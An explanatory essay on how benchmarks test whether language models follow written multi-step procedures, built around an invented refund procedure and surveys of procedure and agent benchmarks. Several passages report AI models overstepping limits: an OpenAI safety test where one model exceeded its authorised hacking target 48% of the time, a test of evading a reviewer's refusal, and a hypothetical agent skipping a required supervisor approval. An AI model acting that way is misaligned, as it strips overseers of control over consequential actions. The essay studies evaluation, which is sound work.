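# Testing whether language models follow multi-step procedures: what benchmarks miss and what realistic datasets need

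## What a procedure is and how language models are tested

Procedure following is the ability to carry out a set of steps as written, which means taking the steps that apply to the case, skipping those that do not, and stopping where the text requires it. People do this in banks, clinics, warehouses and government offices. Companies now give the same written procedures to software built on language models, mostly by pasting the whole text into the model's instructions, and researchers have begun to test how well that works. *Compile, Then Page* (2026), a paper on turning such procedures into executable programs, describes customer-facing work by these systems as a procedure-following problem "to a first approximation". The procedures for this work specify what to do, what to verify first and when to decline.

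### Models, agents and benchmarks

A large language model is an AI program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the training into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model to give it a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine it with more specific examples and with rewards for good outputs. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, explains that the finished model on its own only takes in text and produces text. It answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls.

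An agent is a language model that acts over several turns by calling tools such as email, databases or a file system. Some definitions emphasize independence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as making plans, adapting as it goes and acting on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". That phrase doesn't suit the many office procedures that require oversight. Software that waits for a supervisor's signature before it pays out money is still an agent, even though a human oversees that step.

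To send the email or open the database, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the order-lookup tool and an order number. Other software runs the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes this as a loop that repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call.

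The harness is the software that drives the loop. It gives the model its tools, passes on the results and limits the run. Hugging Face separates the harness from the "scaffolding", meaning the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for reading test results because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters for long procedures because a harness that drops the early part of a long conversation may drop the procedure with it, and the resulting failure would be little evidence about the model's ability.

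A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Each task specifies its inputs and what counts as success. Since a model's output varies from run to run, careful testers run each task several times. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that is useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but adds that they cannot meet every aim of evaluation. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure.

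A run produces a trace, the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. It also leaves the environment in a final state, which may not match what the agent said. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the flight is booked only if the database contains a reservation. A tester can check the final state alone (an outcome check) or check whether the agent took the required steps (a process check).

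### Procedures and their parts

A procedure is a written set of steps for a type of case, including the conditions that decide which steps apply. A standard operating procedure, or SOP, is a procedure that an organisation has adopted as binding for its staff or software. *Guidance for Preparing Standard Operating Procedures* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2001) defines an SOP as "a set of written instructions that document a routine or repetitive activity". According to the guidance, an SOP should give unambiguous steps in order, with enough detail for someone with limited experience but a basic understanding to do the work unsupervised. Generally, the immediate supervisor and a quality assurance officer review and approve it. This approval distinguishes an SOP from other procedures, such as a cake recipe.

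Business SOPs tend to branch. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from records of the Chinese services company Meituan, describes an SOP as a standard route with conditional branches or complex constraints. The invented procedure below, for damaged deliveries at an online shop, illustrates the vocabulary for those branches.

1. Find the order.
2. If the customer reported the damage more than 14 days after delivery, refuse the refund and stop.
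3. Ask the customer for a photo of the damage.
4. If the price is over $200, get a supervisor's approval. If the supervisor refuses, stop.
5. If the customer has had two refunds in the past 90 days, refer the case to the fraud team and stop.
6. State the return conditions.
7. Get the customer's confirmation.
8. Issue the refund.
9. Log it.

A decision point is a place in a procedure where the next step depends on a condition. The refund procedure has four: the date of the report, the price, the supervisor's answer and the customer's refund history. Step 4 contains two of them, which is easy to miss. A path is the sequence of steps a procedure prescribes for a particular case. Four yes-or-no questions could combine in sixteen ways, but the refund procedure has only six paths, partly because a late report ends the case before the price matters and a cheap item never goes to the supervisor.

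| Facts of the case | Steps | How the case ends |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | 1 and 2 | Refusal |
| Report in time, $200 or less, fewer than two recent refunds | 1 to 9, no approval needed | Refund |
| Report in time, $200 or less, two recent refunds | 1 to 5, no approval needed | Fraud team |
| Report in time, over $200, supervisor refuses | 1 to 4 | Stop without a refund |
| Report in time, over $200, supervisor approves, fewer than two recent refunds | 1 to 9, with approval | Refund |
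| Report in time, over $200, supervisor approves, two recent refunds | 1 to 5, with approval | Fraud team |

A stop condition is a situation in which the procedure requires the worker to halt, hold or hand over the case. Here, three stop conditions end the worker's part early: the late report, the supervisor's refusal and the two recent refunds. Waiting for the supervisor's answer is a hold, after which the case may continue.

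Suppose a customer reports a broken $340 espresso machine three days after delivery and has had no earlier refunds. A correct trace would show a call to the order-lookup tool and its result, a message asking for a photo, the photo, a request to the supervisor, the supervisor's approval, a check of the refund history, a message with the return conditions, the customer's agreement, a call to the refund tool and a log entry. A broken $60 kettle reported on the same day would produce the same kind of ending and nearly the same trace, missing only the exchange with the supervisor.

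The procedure has some problems. Logging comes last, so an agent that follows the procedure exactly logs refunds but not refusals. A supervisor may spend time approving a refund that step 5 then sends to the fraud team. The procedure also has no instruction for a customer who never sends the photo or who declines to confirm. The count of six paths assumes that both steps succeed; a fuller version would make each a decision point, which would add paths.

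### Four abilities that resemble it

Procedure following means doing what a given procedure requires in the case at hand and nothing it forbids. Several other abilities are so similar that a test of procedure following can accidentally measure one of them instead.

Following a procedure differs from solving a problem whose method is left open. Suppose an agent has to work out how much to refund for one broken item from a discounted bundle of three. Several methods would work, and whoever checks the answer needs only the amount. When the agent follows a procedure, someone else has already chosen the method. *PROCBENCH* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed around that difference. Its tasks provide the whole procedure, so the model doesn't have to search for a method. They require almost no knowledge beyond basic language comprehension, and each step is easy for a person.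 In one task, the model deletes listed letters from a string one at a time and writes down what is left after each deletion.

Planning a method is different again. If the shop had no rules for damaged deliveries and the manager asked the agent to draft some, the agent would be writing a procedure instead of following one. Jens Rasmussen made this distinction for human operators in his 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*. In familiar work, he wrote, a stored rule or procedure controls the sequence of actions. It may come from the worker's own experience or from someone else, as an instruction or a recipe. In unfamiliar situations, where no rule is available, the person has to state the goal, think of possible plans and test them against it by trying them out or reasoning about their effects.

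Rasmussen also showed how hard the switch between the two can be. He quoted testimony to Congress by operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of whom recalled the crew trying to work out which procedure to use when nobody had written one for what was happening. A smaller version of this problem occurs at the refund desk when a parcel arrives undamaged but with the wrong item in it, and none of the six paths applies. An agent that carries out the nine steps anyway is not following the procedure, because the procedure is for another type of case.

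Another task is to obey a single instruction about form, such as "write the refusal in fewer than 100 words". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely known benchmark built from such instructions. Its prompts, about 500 in all, cover 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, for instance by counting words or mentions of a keyword. An instruction about length applies whatever the facts of the order are, so an agent could keep every refusal under 100 words and still refuse the wrong customers.

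The last of the four is knowing how something is usually done. A model whose training data included thousands of shops' returns pages may well give a sensible account of how shops handle damaged goods. If 30 days is the usual limit on those pages, an agent working from habit would accept a report on day 20, although step 2 requires a refusal. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is about this sort of conflict and whether models can "unlearn stubborn training conventions" to follow real instructions. The confusion is hard to spot because custom and procedure agree most of the time. An agent that has read step 2 and one that has ignored it behave identically on day 3, so a tester who never tries day 20 cannot tell them apart.

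In real work these abilities overlap. Step 4 requires a message that a supervisor can act on, step 6 requires clear writing, and step 2 requires correct arithmetic with dates. EPA assumes a reader with "a basic understanding" because no document spells out everything. Fujisawa and colleagues remove nearly all of these other demands by using letters and numbers, which isolates the ability to follow steps but makes the tasks look little like anyone's job. If an agent given a realistic procedure refunds a late claim, it may have disregarded step 2 or miscounted the days. The final state of the records will not show which happened, but the trace might.

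### Two hard cases for the definition

In the example of the $340 espresso machine, the agent finds the order, gets the photo, checks the history, states the conditions, receives the customer's agreement, issues the refund and logs it, but never contacts a supervisor. The supervisor would have approved the refund, so the right customer still receives the right amount.

By the definition, the agent did not follow the procedure, because step 4 required an approval in this case and nobody gave one. Even if the approval was only a means to a correct refund, the agent could not have known what the supervisor would answer, so it was lucky that the refund was correct. Step 4 reserves the decision on expensive items for a person, perhaps because supervisors hear about things that the order database does not contain, such as a dispute with the courier over that shipment. This run would pass a check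 on the refund alone but fail a check on the steps. Fujisawa and colleagues score these separately, with one measure for the final answer and another for the complete sequence.

In the other case, someone revises the procedure and mistakenly changes step 2 to require refusing the refund if the customer reported the damage *within* 14 days. The agent then refuses a customer who reported it the morning after delivery, but not one who waited three months. The agent has followed the procedure, though hardly anyone would call this good work.

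The narrow definition seems better than a wider one in which following a procedure means doing what its writers intended. The wider definition would give the answer everybody wants for this slip, but it would make every score depend on a guess about intentions, and "obvious" mistakes are not always mistakes. The order of steps 4 and 5 also looks wrong to an outsider, yet the shop may have a reason for it. An agent allowed to fix whatever looks odd could remove the approval step. The narrow definition is preferable as long as it is used only to judge whether the agent followed the procedure, not whether it should have.

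A careful employee would probably hold the case and ask instead. That departs from the procedure as written, since step 2 calls for a refusal. The writers can change this by adding a line that tells the worker to stop and ask a supervisor whenever a step appears to be wrong. This becomes a stop condition like the others, and an agent that pauses is then following the procedure. Correcting the step is still up to whoever approves the document. EPA's guidance requires an update and a new approval whenever a procedure changes, so a worker has little room to rewrite step 2 in the middle of a case.

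Contradictions in a procedure are worse than slips, because an agent cannot comply with two steps that rule each other out. Wang and colleagues found both logical inconsistencies and self-contradictions in the business SOPs they collected, which staff had put together bit by bit. They kept the inconsistencies to test robustness but went back to the users to resolve the contradictions, so that each task had a single correct answer.

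Anthropic reports a real run close to this boundary. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark scored the run as a failure, but Anthropic judged the result a better solution for the user. Under the definition used here, whether the agent followed the policy depends on what the policy allows and requires, not on the score or the user's benefit. If the policy forbade the move, the agent broke it. If the policy allowed the move and the agent also did everything it required, the agent followed the policy and the scoring rule was wrong.

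## The argument that common benchmarks miss procedure following

An online shop choosing a model to handle damaged deliveries would probably start with the scores that developers publish. Those scores come mostly from tests of mathematics, coding, research and computer use, and people disagree about how much they reveal about a model's ability to follow the shop's nine steps. The sceptical argument has three premises.

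1. Written procedures with conditions govern much consequential work.
2. The benchmarks that the field relies on give a model a goal and score the end result.
3. Scores on those benchmarks do not stand in for procedure following.

If these premises are true, the common benchmarks fail to measure an ability that much important work depends on. Most of the disagreement is about whether their scores can stand in for a direct test of procedure following. They could if models that scored well also reliably followed procedures, just as an eye test could stand in for a hearing test if people with good eyesight always had good hearing.

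### How much work runs on written procedures

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examines how far AI benchmarks represent work inside organisations. It distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty, which arises when someone has to get information, decisions or permission from other people. In its example, giving a patient a routine dose of medicine is technically simple, but a nurse may not do it until a physician has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has checked it. A nurse who skips the pharmacist's check could harm the patient even after measuring the dose perfectly.

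Their other main example fits the premise less well. After a merger, someone in human resources has to work out a group of employees' official start dates. The answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees, and these may contradict each other. This is hard organisational work, but nobody has written a procedure for it. Barres and colleagues also point out that authority in a firm rarely follows a single rule set out in advance. Chains of command may overlap, and some are implicit.

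The premise therefore applies mainly to routine work. According to the same study, which draws on organisation theory from the 1970s, organisations can rely on rules and hierarchy when work is predictable, but depend more on information systems and direct contact between departments as uncertainty rises. This fits EPA's definition, which ties SOPs to routine or repetitive work. Routine work includes refunds, medication and payments, so the ability to follow procedures is still important, though "much" is a judgement here and not a measured share.

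A procedure can be precise enough to test and still need a language model, because some of its steps require judgment. In the refund procedure, somebody has to judge whether the photo shows damage and whether "fine, I suppose" counts as the customer's confirmation. Steps like these are the reason for using a language model, and they come between steps that allow no discretion. Some steps could be programmed instead, and *Compile, Then Page* takes procedures partly in that direction.

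### What the common benchmarks provide and score

Six well-known tests illustrate the premise about goals and results. Mathematics tests are the simplest. SWE-bench uses real problem reports from open-source software projects, and Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete at a computer's command line. GDPval consists of assignments from professional occupations. TheAgentCompany has the agent work as an employee of a simulated software company. IFEval, described earlier, checks whether a text follows instructions about its form.

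| Test | What the model receives | What the testers score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test | A problem | The final answer |
| SWE-bench | A software project and a report of a problem in it | Whether the changed code passes tests |
| Terminal-Bench | A written task and a computer to run commands on | Whether the final state passes tests |
| GDPval | An assignment with its reference files | The finished work, compared with a professional's |
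| TheAgentCompany | An assignment, office software and simulated colleagues | Checkpoints, some of them before the end |
| IFEval | A writing request with limits on form | Whether the text keeps to the limits |

The first four rows fit the premise. If the refund desk were modeled on SWE-bench, the agent would receive the customer's complaint and access to the order database. The testers would check whether the right amount reached the right customer, so an agent could pass without asking the supervisor about the $340 espresso machine.

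The argument applies only partly to TheAgentCompany, because an agent can earn credit for intermediate results. In one task, the agent works out that a colleague's requested items exceed the budget and then negotiates a smaller request. But the checkpoints measure progress towards a goal, and the agent generally chooses how to get from one to the next. IFEval gives the model rules and checks whether it follows them, but the rules have no order and no branches that depend on the facts of a case.

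These omissions don't make the benchmarks bad tests. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that holding organisational conditions constant can be essential for identifying technical ability. A mathematics test would measure mathematical ability less well if candidates needed a supervisor's signature before using calculus.

### What developers report

Developers have moved on from several of these tests. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, include Terminal-Bench and newer mathematics tests, but not SWE-bench, GDPval, TheAgentCompany or IFEval. The same is true of Google DeepMind's table for its Gemini 4 models, whose 17 rows range from repairing software to reading charts and managing a simulated vending business.

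Anthropic's 9 November release post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes gains in coding, reasoning and vision. R&D World (2026) compiled a table of scores for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic's June documentation. The table covers Terminal-Bench, two versions of SWE-bench, expert-level exam questions, web research and computer use.

AutomationBench is the benchmark closest to office procedures in the OpenAI and Google tables. It comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. OpenAI lists it under professional work and Google under knowledge work. Neither company explains in its announcement whether the agent receives a written procedure or what it must do to pass, so the name alone is not good evidence that either reports a test of procedure following.

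Those who run a benchmark can also add procedural rules to it. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, it added several instructions. One was to create a new test file only where the project's conventions required it or no existing file was suitable, a conditional rule of the kind found in SOPs. However, the reported number is a coding score, which doesn't show how often the model obeyed the rule.

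OpenAI's safety tests come closer to measuring procedure following. In one, the model gets a difficult or impossible hacking task, and testers record whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another, an automatic reviewer refuses an action that the model has requested. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the refusal, even when OpenAI made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible to complete otherwise. This second test resembles the refund procedure's rule that the agent must stop if the supervisor says no. But it covers only one kind of stop, and an agent that respects every refusal may still fail to ask for the photo.

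A customer testimonial on Google's page praises Gemini 4 for reasoning about specialised tasks "without detailed prior logic or instructions". This suggests that buyers often want this ability instead of procedure following. It is valuable, but it is needed when no procedure exists.

### A count of 522 benchmarks

Three release announcements are a small sample. In November 2026, Barres and colleagues published a study of a much larger one, covering 522 prominent benchmarks. They took 106 from two industry indices, 321 from conference papers that had won an award or a prominent presentation slot, and 166 that at least two of five leading developers had reported for their flagship models. These counts add up to more than 522 because some benchmarks are on more than one list.

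For each benchmark, the researchers looked for six organisational conditions:

- dependence on other people's activities
- information that other people hold or that conflicts
- limits on who may decide
- required timing or order
- conflicting interests or consequences for the agent
- circumstances that change during the work

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labelled the benchmarks using the researchers' definitions. It read the paper describing each benchmark, or a web page if there was no paper. For each condition, it recorded whether the paper mentioned the condition anywhere, whether the paper presented it as part of the benchmark's own tasks, environment or scoring, and whether the paper reported a separate result for it. Every "yes" required a word-for-word quotation, and the researchers discarded any label whose quotation was not found in a search of the paper.

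By this method, 312 of the benchmarks (60%) mention at least one condition, 118 (23%) claim at least one and 81 (16%) measure at least one separately. About half of the 118 claim only one.

The quotation check guards against invented evidence but not misreading. To test consistency, the researchers ran the labelling again for 40 benchmarks, and the two runs agreed on 94% of the "claim" labels. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because more than nine in ten of these labels in the full sample are "no". Two runs that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 86% of the time. The labelling also depends on what papers describe, so if a benchmark's scoring checks for approvals but its paper doesn't mention this, the labelling misses it.

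The larger problem for this argument is that the study counts organisational conditions, not procedures. Most of the 118 have little to do with following steps. The most common condition concerns information, and it usually means that the agent must reconcile sources that contradict each other. A finer breakdown is more relevant. In 11 benchmarks the agent's authority rests mainly on a written policy or set of rules, and in 13 a process sets the required order. Even if the two groups do not overlap, they total 24 benchmarks, under 5% of the sample.

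The 23% figure may be too low. The study counts a written policy as a matter of authority only when it sets out what the agent's role may decide or grant, not when it merely specifies the task. PROCBENCH, with its letter-deleting tasks, involves no organisation and would probably get no label, although it tests little besides procedure following. So 23% is neither an upper nor a lower bound for procedure tests. The study does support the weaker claim that written rules and prescribed sequences are uncommon in the benchmarks people pay attention to.

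Barres and Barton work at Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks and would presumably benefit from demand for new ones. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results on one of the company's benchmarks. Barres is also the first author of τ²-bench, which the study uses as an example, and the study discloses this. These connections don't make the count wrong, and the study includes its definitions and prompts, so a sceptic can repeat the labelling.

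### Knowing a procedure and following one

Some tests are entirely about procedures but do not test whether a model follows them. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,305 sets of steps from wikiHow, a website of step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, removed the sets that were not ordered tasks, cut unnecessary steps from the rest, and rearranged steps where it judged the order wrong. The remaining 6,885 procedures fall into 81 categories and include making cake flour from ordinary flour and blurring the background in a video call.

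The researchers derived five tasks from each procedure and gave them to 12 models, two of which they ran in two settings. When the task was to write the next step, a smaller model trained as a judge checked whether the answer contained an error that would defeat the goal.

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four candidates | 78.8% |
| Choose a missing step from four candidates | 78.2% |
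| Find the step that comes from another procedure | 71.1% |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% |

Reordering was the hardest task, even though the model was given every step. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, though newer models have since overtaken it on many tests. It restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps.

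The objection to this result is that several orders may be valid. Someone making a salad can wash the lettuce before or after slicing the tomatoes. Rahmani and colleagues accept the point and call exact agreement a strict measure. It also becomes stricter as procedures get longer, because two steps have two possible orders and nine have 362,880, and one harmless swap can fail a long procedure. On a measure that gives partial credit for orders close to the original, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell only from 86.8 to 76.6 over the same range.

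Many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were probably harmless. When it wrote whole procedures from scratch, the judge, which accepts different orders as long as the necessary actions are kept, found 92.1% of them valid. The order counted as right is also sometimes wrong. When people checked 200 of the filtered wikiHow procedures, a majority of the checkers considered 81.5% correct. The 33.1% score therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the model's long sequences would fail in practice.

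Even a perfect version of StepBench would not show whether a model follows the refund desk's procedure. StepBench withholds or scrambles part of a procedure and requires the model to supply what is missing, whereas an employee following an SOP already has the steps in the right order. If the researchers shuffled the shop's nine steps, a sensible model might put the fraud check before the supervisor's approval to save the supervisor's time, and StepBench would mark it wrong. That model might still follow the shop's order faithfully once it had read it, while a model that restored the order perfectly might skip the approval in a real case.

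Familiarity probably helps with this kind of knowledge. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 wikiHow procedures published in 2026, after most of the models had come out, and adjusted for differences in topic and length. Average scores for choosing or detecting steps hardly changed, but reordering scores fell by 8.3 points and the share of valid full procedures fell by 16.2 points. They caution that the two collections were made differently, so memory is only one possible explanation. Familiarity matters less in an SOP test because the model does not have to remember the procedure.

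*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write procedures, on a larger scale. The researchers extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages on 14 topics and set aside 7,000 for a benchmark. The model receives a goal, a list of the things it may use and the required number of steps, and it writes the steps. A judging model then looks for critical failures, which are omissions, contradictions or other faults serious enough to prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 80.5% of the cases used to check it.

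One of the failures they describe looks like a missed stop condition. The goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment by the required legal steps. The original procedure gives the other owners 30 days to offer to buy the share, but the model's version goes straight from notifying them to transferring ownership. An agent that did this with the 30-day rule in its instructions would have broken the procedure, but this model was never given the rule. It either did not know about the wait or did not think to include it. A company would fix that by giving the model the written procedure, which would not help with an agent that ignores what it has read.

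### Whether scores rise and fall together

A benchmark that tests another ability can still be useful for judging procedure following if its scores correlate, across models, with scores on benchmarks that test procedure following.

In StepBench, scores on the five tasks correlate closely with the share of full procedures that are valid. Rahmani and colleagues ranked the 14 model configurations on each measure and found rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the models range from very small ones to one of OpenAI's strongest at the time, and across such a wide range almost any two tests of language ability would produce similar rankings. When models are more alike, a task score can be a poor guide to whether they write valid procedures. Two versions of the same small model, Qwen3 4B, detected wrong steps almost equally often (49.7% and 49.9%), yet one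 wrote valid procedures 11.2% of the time and the other 57.3%.

These tests all measure knowledge of procedures. Princeton's *Provider*, a leaderboard page for Google's models, allows a comparison involving written rules. It lists scores on τ-bench, in which a customer-service agent works under a written policy, and on GAIA, in which the agent answers questions using whatever method it chooses.

| Model | τ-bench, airline tasks ("clean" version) | GAIA |
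|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 46.7% |

τ-bench and GAIA rank the models in nearly the same order, with only the top two changing places, but the gaps between models differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 10 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on τ-bench and almost 24 ahead on GAIA. With only four models from one developer, the similar order hints that the abilities go together but does not show how closely. The condition of the test also affects scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original airline tasks, 19 points below its score on the clean version.

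Chang and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, because they changed models' ability instead of only comparing models. They trained three models with the judge's verdicts as a reward. Scores on their own benchmark of procedure writing rose by 13.2, 10.1 and 10.6 points, while the average change across 12 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, logic and chat was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The standard tests therefore showed almost none of the improvement. Across models, however, procedure writing improved steadily with size and stage of training, as general ability does. This suggests that the ability to write procedures rises with general ability but can also improve without it. Procedure following may well behave the same way, though this experiment did not test it.

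One practical objection is that the most capable models lead on nearly everything, so a separate procedure test would add little. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported new highs for both models on various outside benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on an index that combines several tests. In Google's table, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score in 14 of the 17 rows, although Google chose the rows. If the objection holds, a shop could pick a leading model and expect it to be among the best at refunds.

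But a model with a good general score may still do poorly at a particular kind of work. OpenAI lists five models with scores on both AutomationBench and an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Combined index | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 41.4% |
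| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 18.1% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are practically tied on the index, but the newer model succeeds more than twice as often on AutomationBench. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.2. Five models are too few to make that number very informative, and their index scores are close together, which makes a weak correlation more likely. AutomationBench also may not test procedure following, so the table can't show that the index fails to predict that ability. It does show that models with similar index scores can perform very differently on business tasks.

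The same two models differed more sharply on the safety test described above. Their index scores were almost equal, but one went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the other never did. OpenAI designed that test after an incident with its own agents, and may have trained the newer model with such cases in mind. Still, an organisation that had only the index scores could not tell which model was more likely to stay within a limit.

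Even a perfect correlation would only predict the order of the models, not whether the best one is good enough. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest AutomationBench score in Google's table, 53.9%, so it fails almost half the time. A shop deciding whether to let an agent pay out money needs the failure rate on procedures like its own. It also needs to know what the failures are, because refusing a valid claim is annoying, but paying $340 without approval is a different sort of problem.

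The objection is strongest as advice about upgrades. The table includes two versions of two model series, and both scores rise in each, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Even without a procedure test, someone already using one of these models would have reason to expect the next one to do better, but they wouldn't know by how much.

### Whether the complaint is out of date

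Another reply is that researchers have already acted on the complaint. SOP-Maze, SOP-Bench, HANDBOOK.md, ORGWorld and CXBench all test some part of procedure following, and the older τ-bench combines customer service with written policy, so it is wrong to say that nobody tests this ability.

The count by Barres and colleagues also shows a rise over time. Only 1 of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 is claimed to meet any of the six organisational conditions, compared with 42 of the 129 (33%) published between January and October 2026. Some of the rise is because the industry indices now favour tests of agents.

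The researchers also labelled 523 conference papers on benchmarks that looked organisational or used games, including 48 from the main sample. Of the 523 papers, 77% claim at least one condition. A process sets the required order in 58 of them, and the agent's authority rests on a written policy in 25, compared with 13 and 11 of the prominent benchmarks. So such tests exist, but few are among the benchmarks that indices track, conferences honour and developers report.

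A narrower complaint remains about which tests people rely on to compare models. It is harder to dismiss because the OpenAI and Google tables include none of the procedure benchmarks just named. It could also go out of date quickly, since a developer would only have to add one of them to its table.

Prominent benchmarks influence which abilities improve, as well as which models people buy. As Barres and colleagues point out, developers can work towards whatever has a score. AutomationBench may be an example. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on it, GPT-6 Astra 41.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. Developers may have worked on that kind of task because customers and competitors were watching the score. They may equally have chosen to publish the score because it had gone up.

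## Carrying out many steps without losing track

The simplest procedures have no decision points, so the worker does every step in order for every case. These procedures are convenient for testing because researchers can make them as long as they like and have a program compute the correct result of each step. If a model has the whole list and can easily do each step in isolation, a wrong result on a long list suggests a failure of execution, such as losing its place, misreading an earlier value or stopping too soon.

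### Long lists of easy steps

PROCBENCH, the benchmark with the letter-deleting task, was an early test of this kind. Fujisawa and colleagues tested seven models on 5,520 examples, which covered 23 types of task and ranged from 2 to 25 steps. The table shows, for five of these models, the share of runs in which the model reported every intermediate state correctly.

| Model | 2 to 6 steps | 7 to 16 steps | 17 to 25 steps |
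|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.6% | 56.3% | 33.3% |
| o1-mini | 72.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 28.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 22.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 8.9% | 3.9% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The first column still gives reason for caution about the method, because even o1-preview failed a third of the shortest tasks. Steps that are trivial for a person were not trivial for the model. The scoring may also have caused some of the failures, because GPT-4o converted every model's answer into a standard format before it was scored.

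The difficulty of a step can depend on the material. *Metric Calculating Benchmark* (Moon, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on written instructions for computing 33 measures of how similar two texts are. The instructions average over 5,000 characters, and the researchers replaced the name of each measure with "NLP score" so that models would rely less on memory. GPT-4o got the right final number about 41% of the time. QwQ-32B was right 67% of the time on plain English sentences but 18% on strings of emoji, although the steps were the same.

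### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested much longer lists. The model receives two numbers, x and y, and a procedure that begins with S₁ = x and S₂ = y. Each later line combines two earlier values by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, and the model must return the last value. In general form, a line reads

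Sₜ = Sᵢ ∘ Sⱼ, where max(1, t − k) ≤ i, j < t and i ≠ j.

The symbol ∘ is one of the four operations, and k, the "look-back", limits how many lines back a line may reach. With k = 3, the line for S₇ can use S₄, S₅ and S₆. With a larger k, the model may have to retrieve a value it computed several lines earlier.

The formula can't be exactly what the researchers ran, because with k = 1 it leaves only one value to choose from and each line needs two. In the sample prompt, every line combines the newest result with y, which is probably how the shortest look-back works.

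The procedures have 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 steps, with 100 examples of each length in every dataset. At look-back 1, there are 25 datasets, one for each combination of five kinds of input and five choices of operation (each of the four alone, or a mixture). Look-backs 2 to 7 use only the mixture with each kind of input, which adds 30 datasets. The 55 datasets contain 55,000 examples in total.

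All 15 models have openly available weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They range from about 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion:

- three small models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion)
- Qwen3 4B Thinking and Qwen3 14B
- Mistral 7B, Ministral 3 14B and Magistral Small
- Olmo 3 7B, OpenThinker2 7B, Sarvam 30B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B
- gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5

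The models tested included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but no closed models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The models had no tools. Each configuration ran once, so the results don't show how reliably a model would repeat a success.

Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Six models lost more than 55 percentage points, including the large models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B hardly declined, but only because they were almost always wrong at every length. On the mixed operations, increasing the look-back from 1 to 7 lowered accuracy by a further 24 points on average.

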